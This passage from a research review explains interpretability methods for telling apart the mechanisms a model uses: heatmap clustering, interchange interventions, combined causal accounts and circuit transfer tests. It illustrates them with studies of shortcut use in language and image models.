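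They work out the second possibility for a simple mixture. The model relies on its written reasoning with probability $r$ and is then always right. Otherwise, a shortcut gives the right answer with probability $s$. Accuracy is $r + (1-r)s$, the same expression as for aligned inputs in process dissociation. If the model responds properly to edits exactly when it relies on its reasoning, the filter raises the measured rate from $r$ to

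$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)s}.$$

If $r$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.36, the rate rises from 50 to about 74 per cent.

Pan and Pan's simulation matched the formula with an average error of 0.006, but the simulated data came from the same assumptions as the formula, so the match checks only the calculation. In a more general version of the mixture, counting only correct answers can reverse which of two models appears to rely more on reasoning. In one example, the first model relied on reasoning 45 per cent of the time and the second 70 per cent, but among correct answers the figures were 50 and 31 per cent. This example depends on reasoning succeeding only once in a thousand attempts when no shortcut is available. When Pan and Pan raised that success rate to one in ten, only 3 of the 39,999 hypothetical models they compared with the second model produced a reversal.

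They then tested four deployed language models on arithmetic problems with several dependent steps. They also posed each problem with one intermediate value changed, and counted the response as proper if the model gave the new correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Proper responses, all | Proper responses, correct only | Gap (points) | Gap predicted by simple mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 | 11.7 |
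| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 | 56.3 |

All four gaps are positive, though the first two could be due to chance. The simple mixture predicts gaps 6 to 12 times too large, and fits DeepSeek V4 Flash only if the probability of a successful shortcut is negative. The mixture fails because it allows proper responses only on problems that the model first answered correctly, but GLM-5.3 responded properly on 208 of the 485 problems it first got wrong.

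The number of steps that could be edited accounted for 43 per cent of GLM-5.3's gap, which suggests that difficulty plays a part. Some of the rest has a simpler explanation, because the models solved each changed problem afresh. A proper response therefore meant getting a second, similar problem right, and a model that can solve one is more likely to solve the other. The gap is real, but it provides little evidence about whether the models relied on their written steps.

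Pan and Pan detected no shortcut use under ordinary instructions, although their detector would miss a model that silently used a correct hint. In a separate small test, they told DeepSeek V4 Pro to rely on a stated value that was wrong. It used the value and answered incorrectly in all 12 cases, so keeping only correct answers would have removed every instance of the shortcut. They recommend scoring all answers whenever the right response to an edit is known for every input.

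## Grouping inputs by the computation inside the model

Researchers who use scores and edited inputs can infer a model's mechanism only from its answers. If they have access to the model's internals, they can instead group inputs by how the model processes them.

### Clustering explanation maps

For image classifiers, researchers often start with a heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that contributed to the answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a common way to make one, works backwards from the classifier's output score, dividing that score among the components that produced it until every pixel has a share.

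A few heatmaps are not enough to rule out a shortcut. If a classifier uses a cue in a tenth of its horse pictures, someone who checks ten of them at random has a 35 per cent chance of missing it. Delzer and Bender point out that a person may have to go through many heatmaps before being reasonably sure.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, automated most of this work with a method called spectral relevance analysis. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.) The method has four steps:

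1. Make a heatmap for every image in a class.
2. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
3. Find groups of heatmaps with many links inside the group and few to the outside.
4. Have a person look at images from each group and work out what the heatmaps have in common.

They applied it to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs, and found that the classifier recognised some horse pictures by a printed source tag.

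Clustering by errors would probably have missed these pictures, because the tag usually led to the right answer. Clustering heatmaps doesn't depend on errors, so the groups match regimes more closely. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to large datasets. It ranks classes by how cleanly their heatmaps separate, so researchers know which classes to inspect first.

The groups depend on the analyst's choices. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which recreates the PASCAL VOC analysis, advises trying several ways of embedding and clustering the heatmaps because some are more useful than others for a given problem. Heatmaps also show only where the classifier found its evidence, not what the evidence was. If the tag appeared in different corners, one shortcut could produce several clusters. If a classifier recognised some horses by shape and others by coat colour, the heatmaps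 might highlight the same pixels and fall into one cluster. So the researcher still has to edit the suspected cue and see whether the answer changes.

### Swapping activity between two inputs

Researchers can test a more detailed idea about a network's computation with an interchange intervention, which copies internal activity from one input into the processing of another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it using a network that adds three numbers. Suppose someone proposes that the network first adds the first two numbers, stores the result at a particular place, and then adds the third. The test goes like this:

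1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activity at that place, which should represent 9.
2. Run it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite the activity at that place with the recording.
3. Check whether the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

Without the swap, the network would answer 6. It would also answer 6 after the swap if it didn't use the activity at that place. If the place held the sum of all three numbers, the answer would be 15, and if it held only one of them, 9. Researchers can't tell from this pair of inputs which number it held, because replacing any of the three gives 9, so they repeat the test with many pairs.

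A swap provides stronger evidence than a probe, which is a second model trained to read a value from the network's activity, because a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the answer. When Geiger and colleagues examined a language model, probes found one piece of information in almost every place tested, but swaps showed that the model used it in only a few.

### What a 70 per cent success rate could mean

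Researchers usually measure how faithfully the proposed algorithm describes the network by the share of swaps whose outcome it predicts correctly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask how to interpret an algorithm that succeeds on 70 per cent of swaps. It could be a mostly correct description of what the network does or a misleading one.

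Suppose the account is exactly right for 837 of 1,000 inputs and useless for the rest. If a swap succeeds only when both inputs are among the 837, the success rate is $0.837^2$, or about 70 per cent. The average could be the same if the account were a loose approximation for every input, with about three in ten swaps failing regardless of which inputs are used.

The problem is worse when there are only two possible answers, because a useless account will predict half of the outcomes by luck. An account that is right for just 63 per cent of inputs then also scores 70 per cent:

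$$0.63^2 + (1 - 0.63^2) \times 0.5 \approx 0.70.$$

### The largest set on which an account holds

Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of inputs on which an account of the model's computation never fails. They trained BERT to judge how two sentences full of words like "every", "some" and "no" relate logically, and it reached 88.5 per cent accuracy on new pairs. In one of their accounts, BERT works out how the objects of the two sentences are related and uses the result to reach its answer. In their other accounts, BERT does the same with other phrases.

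They sampled 1,000 sentence pairs that BERT had judged correctly and tried every swap among them, about a million in all. They drew a graph with one point for each sentence pair and linked two points if the swaps between them succeeded in both directions. The account holds perfectly on the inputs in a clique, a set of points that are all linked to one another. To exclude trivial successes, they required each clique to include at least one swap that should change the answer.

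For almost every phrase type, the largest clique contained a significant share of the 1,000 examples. The cliques were much smaller for an older type of network that was only 46 per cent accurate. For sentence objects, the best match was in BERT's fourth layer.

The size of the largest clique can distinguish between possible explanations for a 70 per cent success rate. If the account is exactly right for 837 of 1,000 inputs, those inputs form a clique. If every swap instead has an independent 70 per cent chance of success, two inputs will be linked 49 per cent of the time, and the largest clique will probably contain only about 15 inputs.

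Pîslar and colleagues point out that the method is rigid, because a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same set. It also covers only inputs the model got right, so it can't show which mechanism produced the errors.

### Assigning inputs to different accounts

Pîslar and colleagues loosen the requirement and use several accounts at once. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. The early layers kept the numbers separate, and the last layer held only the total. In the layers between, every account with a specific claim about partial sums was only partly faithful.

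They therefore assign each input to whichever account fits it. For some inputs, a layer might already hold the sum of the first two numbers, while for others it might still hold them separately. They assign inputs that fit neither account to a trivial one, in which the network computes the answer in one step. The trivial account is always faithful because it specifies no intermediate steps.

The assignment uses a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available option at each step without reconsidering earlier ones:

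1. For each account, try the swaps between every two inputs and score the pair 0, 0.5 or 1, according to how many of the two directions succeed.
2. Rank the inputs by their total score under that account.
3. Add inputs to a group in that order, stopping before the group's average score falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Give the account with the largest group the inputs in it, and remove them from the pool.
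5. Repeat with the remaining inputs until none are left or no account can meet the threshold.

The threshold trades faithfulness against coverage, the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial account. Assigning every input to the trivial account gives perfect faithfulness but no coverage. Using one specific account for every input gives full coverage, but that account may often be wrong.

On a second task, GPT-2 small had to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "not (true and not false)". At full faithfulness, single accounts covered at most 50 per cent of the expressions, while a combination of accounts covered 75 per cent. In that combination, the tenth layer still held an original value or operator for some expressions, but for others it held the result of applying the operator. Another combination covered 88 per cent, although neither of its two accounts reached 50 per cent alone.

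With the threshold at 80 per cent, however, each account covered all 64 expressions. The accounts differ on which value the layer holds, so this threshold is too low to choose between them. Because the answer is either true or false, even a useless account would score about 50 per cent.

The groups may also not be regimes, because each test covers only one layer and two inputs can go through the same steps at different layers. If the seventh layer has finished adding the first two numbers for one input but not for another, the difference may disappear by the ninth. A researcher would have to follow the groups through several layers before concluding that the network uses different mechanisms. The algorithm also returns only lists of inputs, so someone still has to work out what each group has in common.

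### Three ways to retrieve a paired item

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses a combined account to study how language models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of people and the foods they love. Earlier researchers had concluded that a model finds the clause containing the pie and uses that clause's position in the list to retrieve the name. The strongest evidence for this came from lists of only two or three clauses, which have at most one middle position.

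Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that models use three mechanisms:

- The *positional* mechanism retrieves the answer from a clause at a given position.
- The *lexical* mechanism retrieves it from the clause that contains the word in the question.
- The *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer to the answer word itself.

All three normally give the same answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them. The researchers made their answers differ by copying the model's internal activity on one list into its processing of another.

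| | Original list | List supplying the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | Tim's choice | Ann's choice |

In the second list, the question is about Ann, and the answer, "pie", is in clause 2. If the copied activity specifies a position, the model should answer "jam", from clause 2 of the original list. If it specifies Ann, the model should answer "ale". If it is a pointer to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the swap has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

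Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the smallest model tested, relied almost entirely on position for the first and last clauses in lists of 20. In the middle of the list, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many other answers came from clauses near the specified position, so the model seemed to represent the position only roughly.

The other two mechanisms compensated for this blur. The model mainly used the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its clause, and the reflexive one when the answer came first. Language models process text from left to right, so the model can attach "Ann" to "pie" when it reaches "pie", but it can't go back and attach "pie" to "Ann".

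The copied activity might have contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second list whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original. The model didn't answer "cod" when they copied activity from the usual layer, but it did when they copied from the next layer, where it had already retrieved the word. The earlier activity must therefore have been a pointer.

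Their combined account gives clause $i$ the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on position. Each of the other terms adds a weight, which also depends on position, to a single clause.

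This account's predictions matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. An account that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating every clause as equally likely (0.50). Much of the improvement comes from allowing the position to be imprecise. With the bell curve alone, the similarity was already between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where in the clause the answer was.

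The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two retrieval tasks, and two of them did ten. The mechanisms' contributions add up to a single score, with weights that vary with the input. In the first and last clauses, the models rely almost entirely on position.

### When one circuit covers two mechanisms

Researchers who don't already have an account of how a model does a task often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the model's behaviour on that task. The usual method measures how much each connection affects the output on each example, averages these scores across examples, and keeps the connections with the highest averages. If the model uses different mechanisms on different examples, the result can be a single circuit made from parts of each mechanism. This is averaging over methods, which Newell warned against in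 1973.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by deliberately mixing two tasks. To score a circuit, they replace the activity outside it with activity from a different prompt and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer to a wrong one. If $m$ is that preference, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}.$$

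A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than keeping nothing. Scores can be negative.

The table shows the scores for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One task was addition, and the other was retrieving paired items, such as the object in box D.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on paired items |
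|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Paired items | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits fail on each other's task, so the model evidently handles the tasks differently. Yet the circuit from the mixture works on both. It shares 15 per cent of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55 per cent with only the paired-items circuit, and 28 per cent with both. A researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that the model has one mechanism for everything in the dataset.

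Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the position of the queried item. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. A circuit "transfers" to another variant if it does about as well there as the circuit found for that variant.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
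|---|---|---|---|
| Paired items | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Naming the recipient in a sentence | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Across three models, circuits transferred both ways in only 43 of 136 pairs. The paired-items task supplied 101 of the pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task. Its result fits the finding that models retrieve items differently depending on position. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the circuit for retrieving the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on first items but only 0.27 on eighth items.

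Rai and colleagues cluster examples to separate mechanisms without knowing the variants in advance. They describe each example by the connections that mattered most for it, group similar examples, and then find a circuit for each group. When they mixed different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task.

The method worked less well within a task. In the seven cases where neither circuit transferred, it mostly separated the two variants. The circuits found from its clusters specialised in different variants clearly in four of those cases and partly in a fifth, while random groups showed a boundary between the variants in two. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms that still need testing.

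### When different circuits do the same thing

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show that the opposite mistake is also possible. They gave five Pythia language models a sequence of words, then ten other words, then the start of the first sequence again. Each model had to copy the rest of the sequence. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training data.

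They used four levels of word frequency and a fifth, mixed condition, and searched for a circuit three times in each condition, which gave 75 circuits across all the models. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different frequency levels shared on average only 37 per cent of the connections found in either. But circuits from the same level shared only about 39 per cent, so most of the variation came from the search method, which has to choose among several routes that work equally well.

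To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose on each kind of input. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the condition where the connections were found. It would be close to zero if the added connections were specialised and 100 per cent if they were equally useful everywhere. It was between 81 and 97 per cent. Connections found only for rare words, for example, helped with common words almost as much as with rare ones.

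Interchange interventions supported the same conclusion. In the four larger models, copying activity between inputs with different word frequencies gave the predicted answer at least 94 per cent of the time, practically the same rate as for inputs with the same word frequency. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects also found circuits that differed in structure but transferred well.

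High transfer would mean little if the test could not detect a real difference, so the researchers built a positive control, a case where they knew two mechanisms existed. They trained ten small networks on a task with two rules. Depending on the first symbol, the network had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a table memorised in training. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of those, disabling one type of component impaired copying but left recall intact, and disabling another type did the reverse. The researchers confirmed this before looking for circuits.

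| | Copying, varying word frequency | Copying or recall |
|---|---|---|
| Connections shared by circuits from the same condition | 39–80% | 79% |
| Connections shared by circuits from different conditions | 37–76% | 21% |
| Transfer efficiency | 81–97% | −6% |

The test detected the two mechanisms in all six networks. This was an easy case, though, because the networks were tiny and used different kinds of component for the two rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the control doesn't show whether the method would detect mechanisms that compete naturally inside a large model. Their circuits also don't distinguish between uses of the same connection at different positions in the text, so the method could miss mechanisms that differ only in position.

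### Testing each circuit on the other group

Rai and colleagues show that one faithful circuit doesn't imply a single mechanism, while Bayat Makou and colleagues show that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. The two papers' results agree where their tasks overlap, even though their conclusions seem to conflict. Continuing a repeated sequence is also a copying task, and all nine of Rai and colleagues' comparisons on it transferred in both directions.

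To tell whether two groups of inputs rely on different mechanisms, a researcher can find a circuit for each group and test whether it transfers to the other. If both circuits transfer, differences in their structure are not evidence of different mechanisms. If neither does, the groups probably rely on different mechanisms.

One-way transfer is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. But Bayat Makou and colleagues also saw uneven transfer where they found no sign of separate mechanisms. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. They think this is because the rare-word circuits were larger. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so that explanation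 doesn't apply directly to their 86 one-way pairs. Even so, the seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task.

When testing a circuit, many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the circuit formed by the connections common to all conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 points, enough to make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. They recommend keeping only the selected connections and repeating the search at least three times. Rai and colleagues estimated the noise in their comparisons by resampling test examples, which doesn't capture variation between searches.

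Good transfer can also mislead if each group mixes inputs that the model handles differently. The cow and camel model uses shape in close-ups and background in distant shots. Suppose a researcher finds one circuit for cows and another for camels. Both groups contain close-ups and distant shots, so each circuit could include both mechanisms and work perfectly on the other group. Transfer would show only that the model treats cows and camels alike. The researcher would have to group the photographs by distance to separate the two mechanisms.

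### Looking for a known shortcut inside a model

Two smaller studies from 2026 examine models in which the researchers already suspected a particular shortcut.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained small language models to turn English requests into database queries. The models were supposed to look up the column names in a description of the database, because the requests use synonyms, such as "url" for a column called "website". One model, trained without these descriptions, still got 94 per cent of table and column names right on new requests, which it could only have done by learning which names usually go with which words.

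They then used three rules to check for the intended mechanism. Changing a column name in the description must change the model's preferred answer. Restoring the original activity at that word in a single layer must undo at least 90 per cent of the change. That layer must be the same across examples. A model trained with descriptions met all three rules on 76 of 100 prompts, but the memorising model also met them on 59.

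The rules therefore only partly separate the two models. The first rule counts a change in either direction, so a model can pass it just by reacting to an unfamiliar word. A simple partial-input test, which removed the descriptions, separated them better. The memorising model still got 94 per cent of names right, while the other model's accuracy fell from 99 to 40 per cent.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched the 144 attention heads of an image network trained on ordinary photographs for any that focus on the text printed in the corner of chest X-rays. An attention head is a component that selects which parts of the input to draw information from. One head focused on the corner text instead of the lungs in 62 per cent of 200 X-rays. When the researchers replaced the text with realistic-looking tissue, the head's attention to the lungs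 rose by about half in those images.

But the diagnosis may not depend on the text even when a head attends to it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head in a version of the network trained to diagnose chest conditions. This changed 4.9 per cent of diagnoses where the head had attended to the text and 5.2 per cent where it hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Disabling two more heads as well raised these figures to 9.8 and 11.7 per cent.

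The researchers conclude that other components carry the same information, so disabling the heads doesn't remove the shortcut. But the results are equally consistent with a network that detects the text without using it to make a diagnosis. Disabling heads can't distinguish between these explanations unless the researchers know they have found all the relevant ones. Replacing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test, but they report only how replacing it affects attention.
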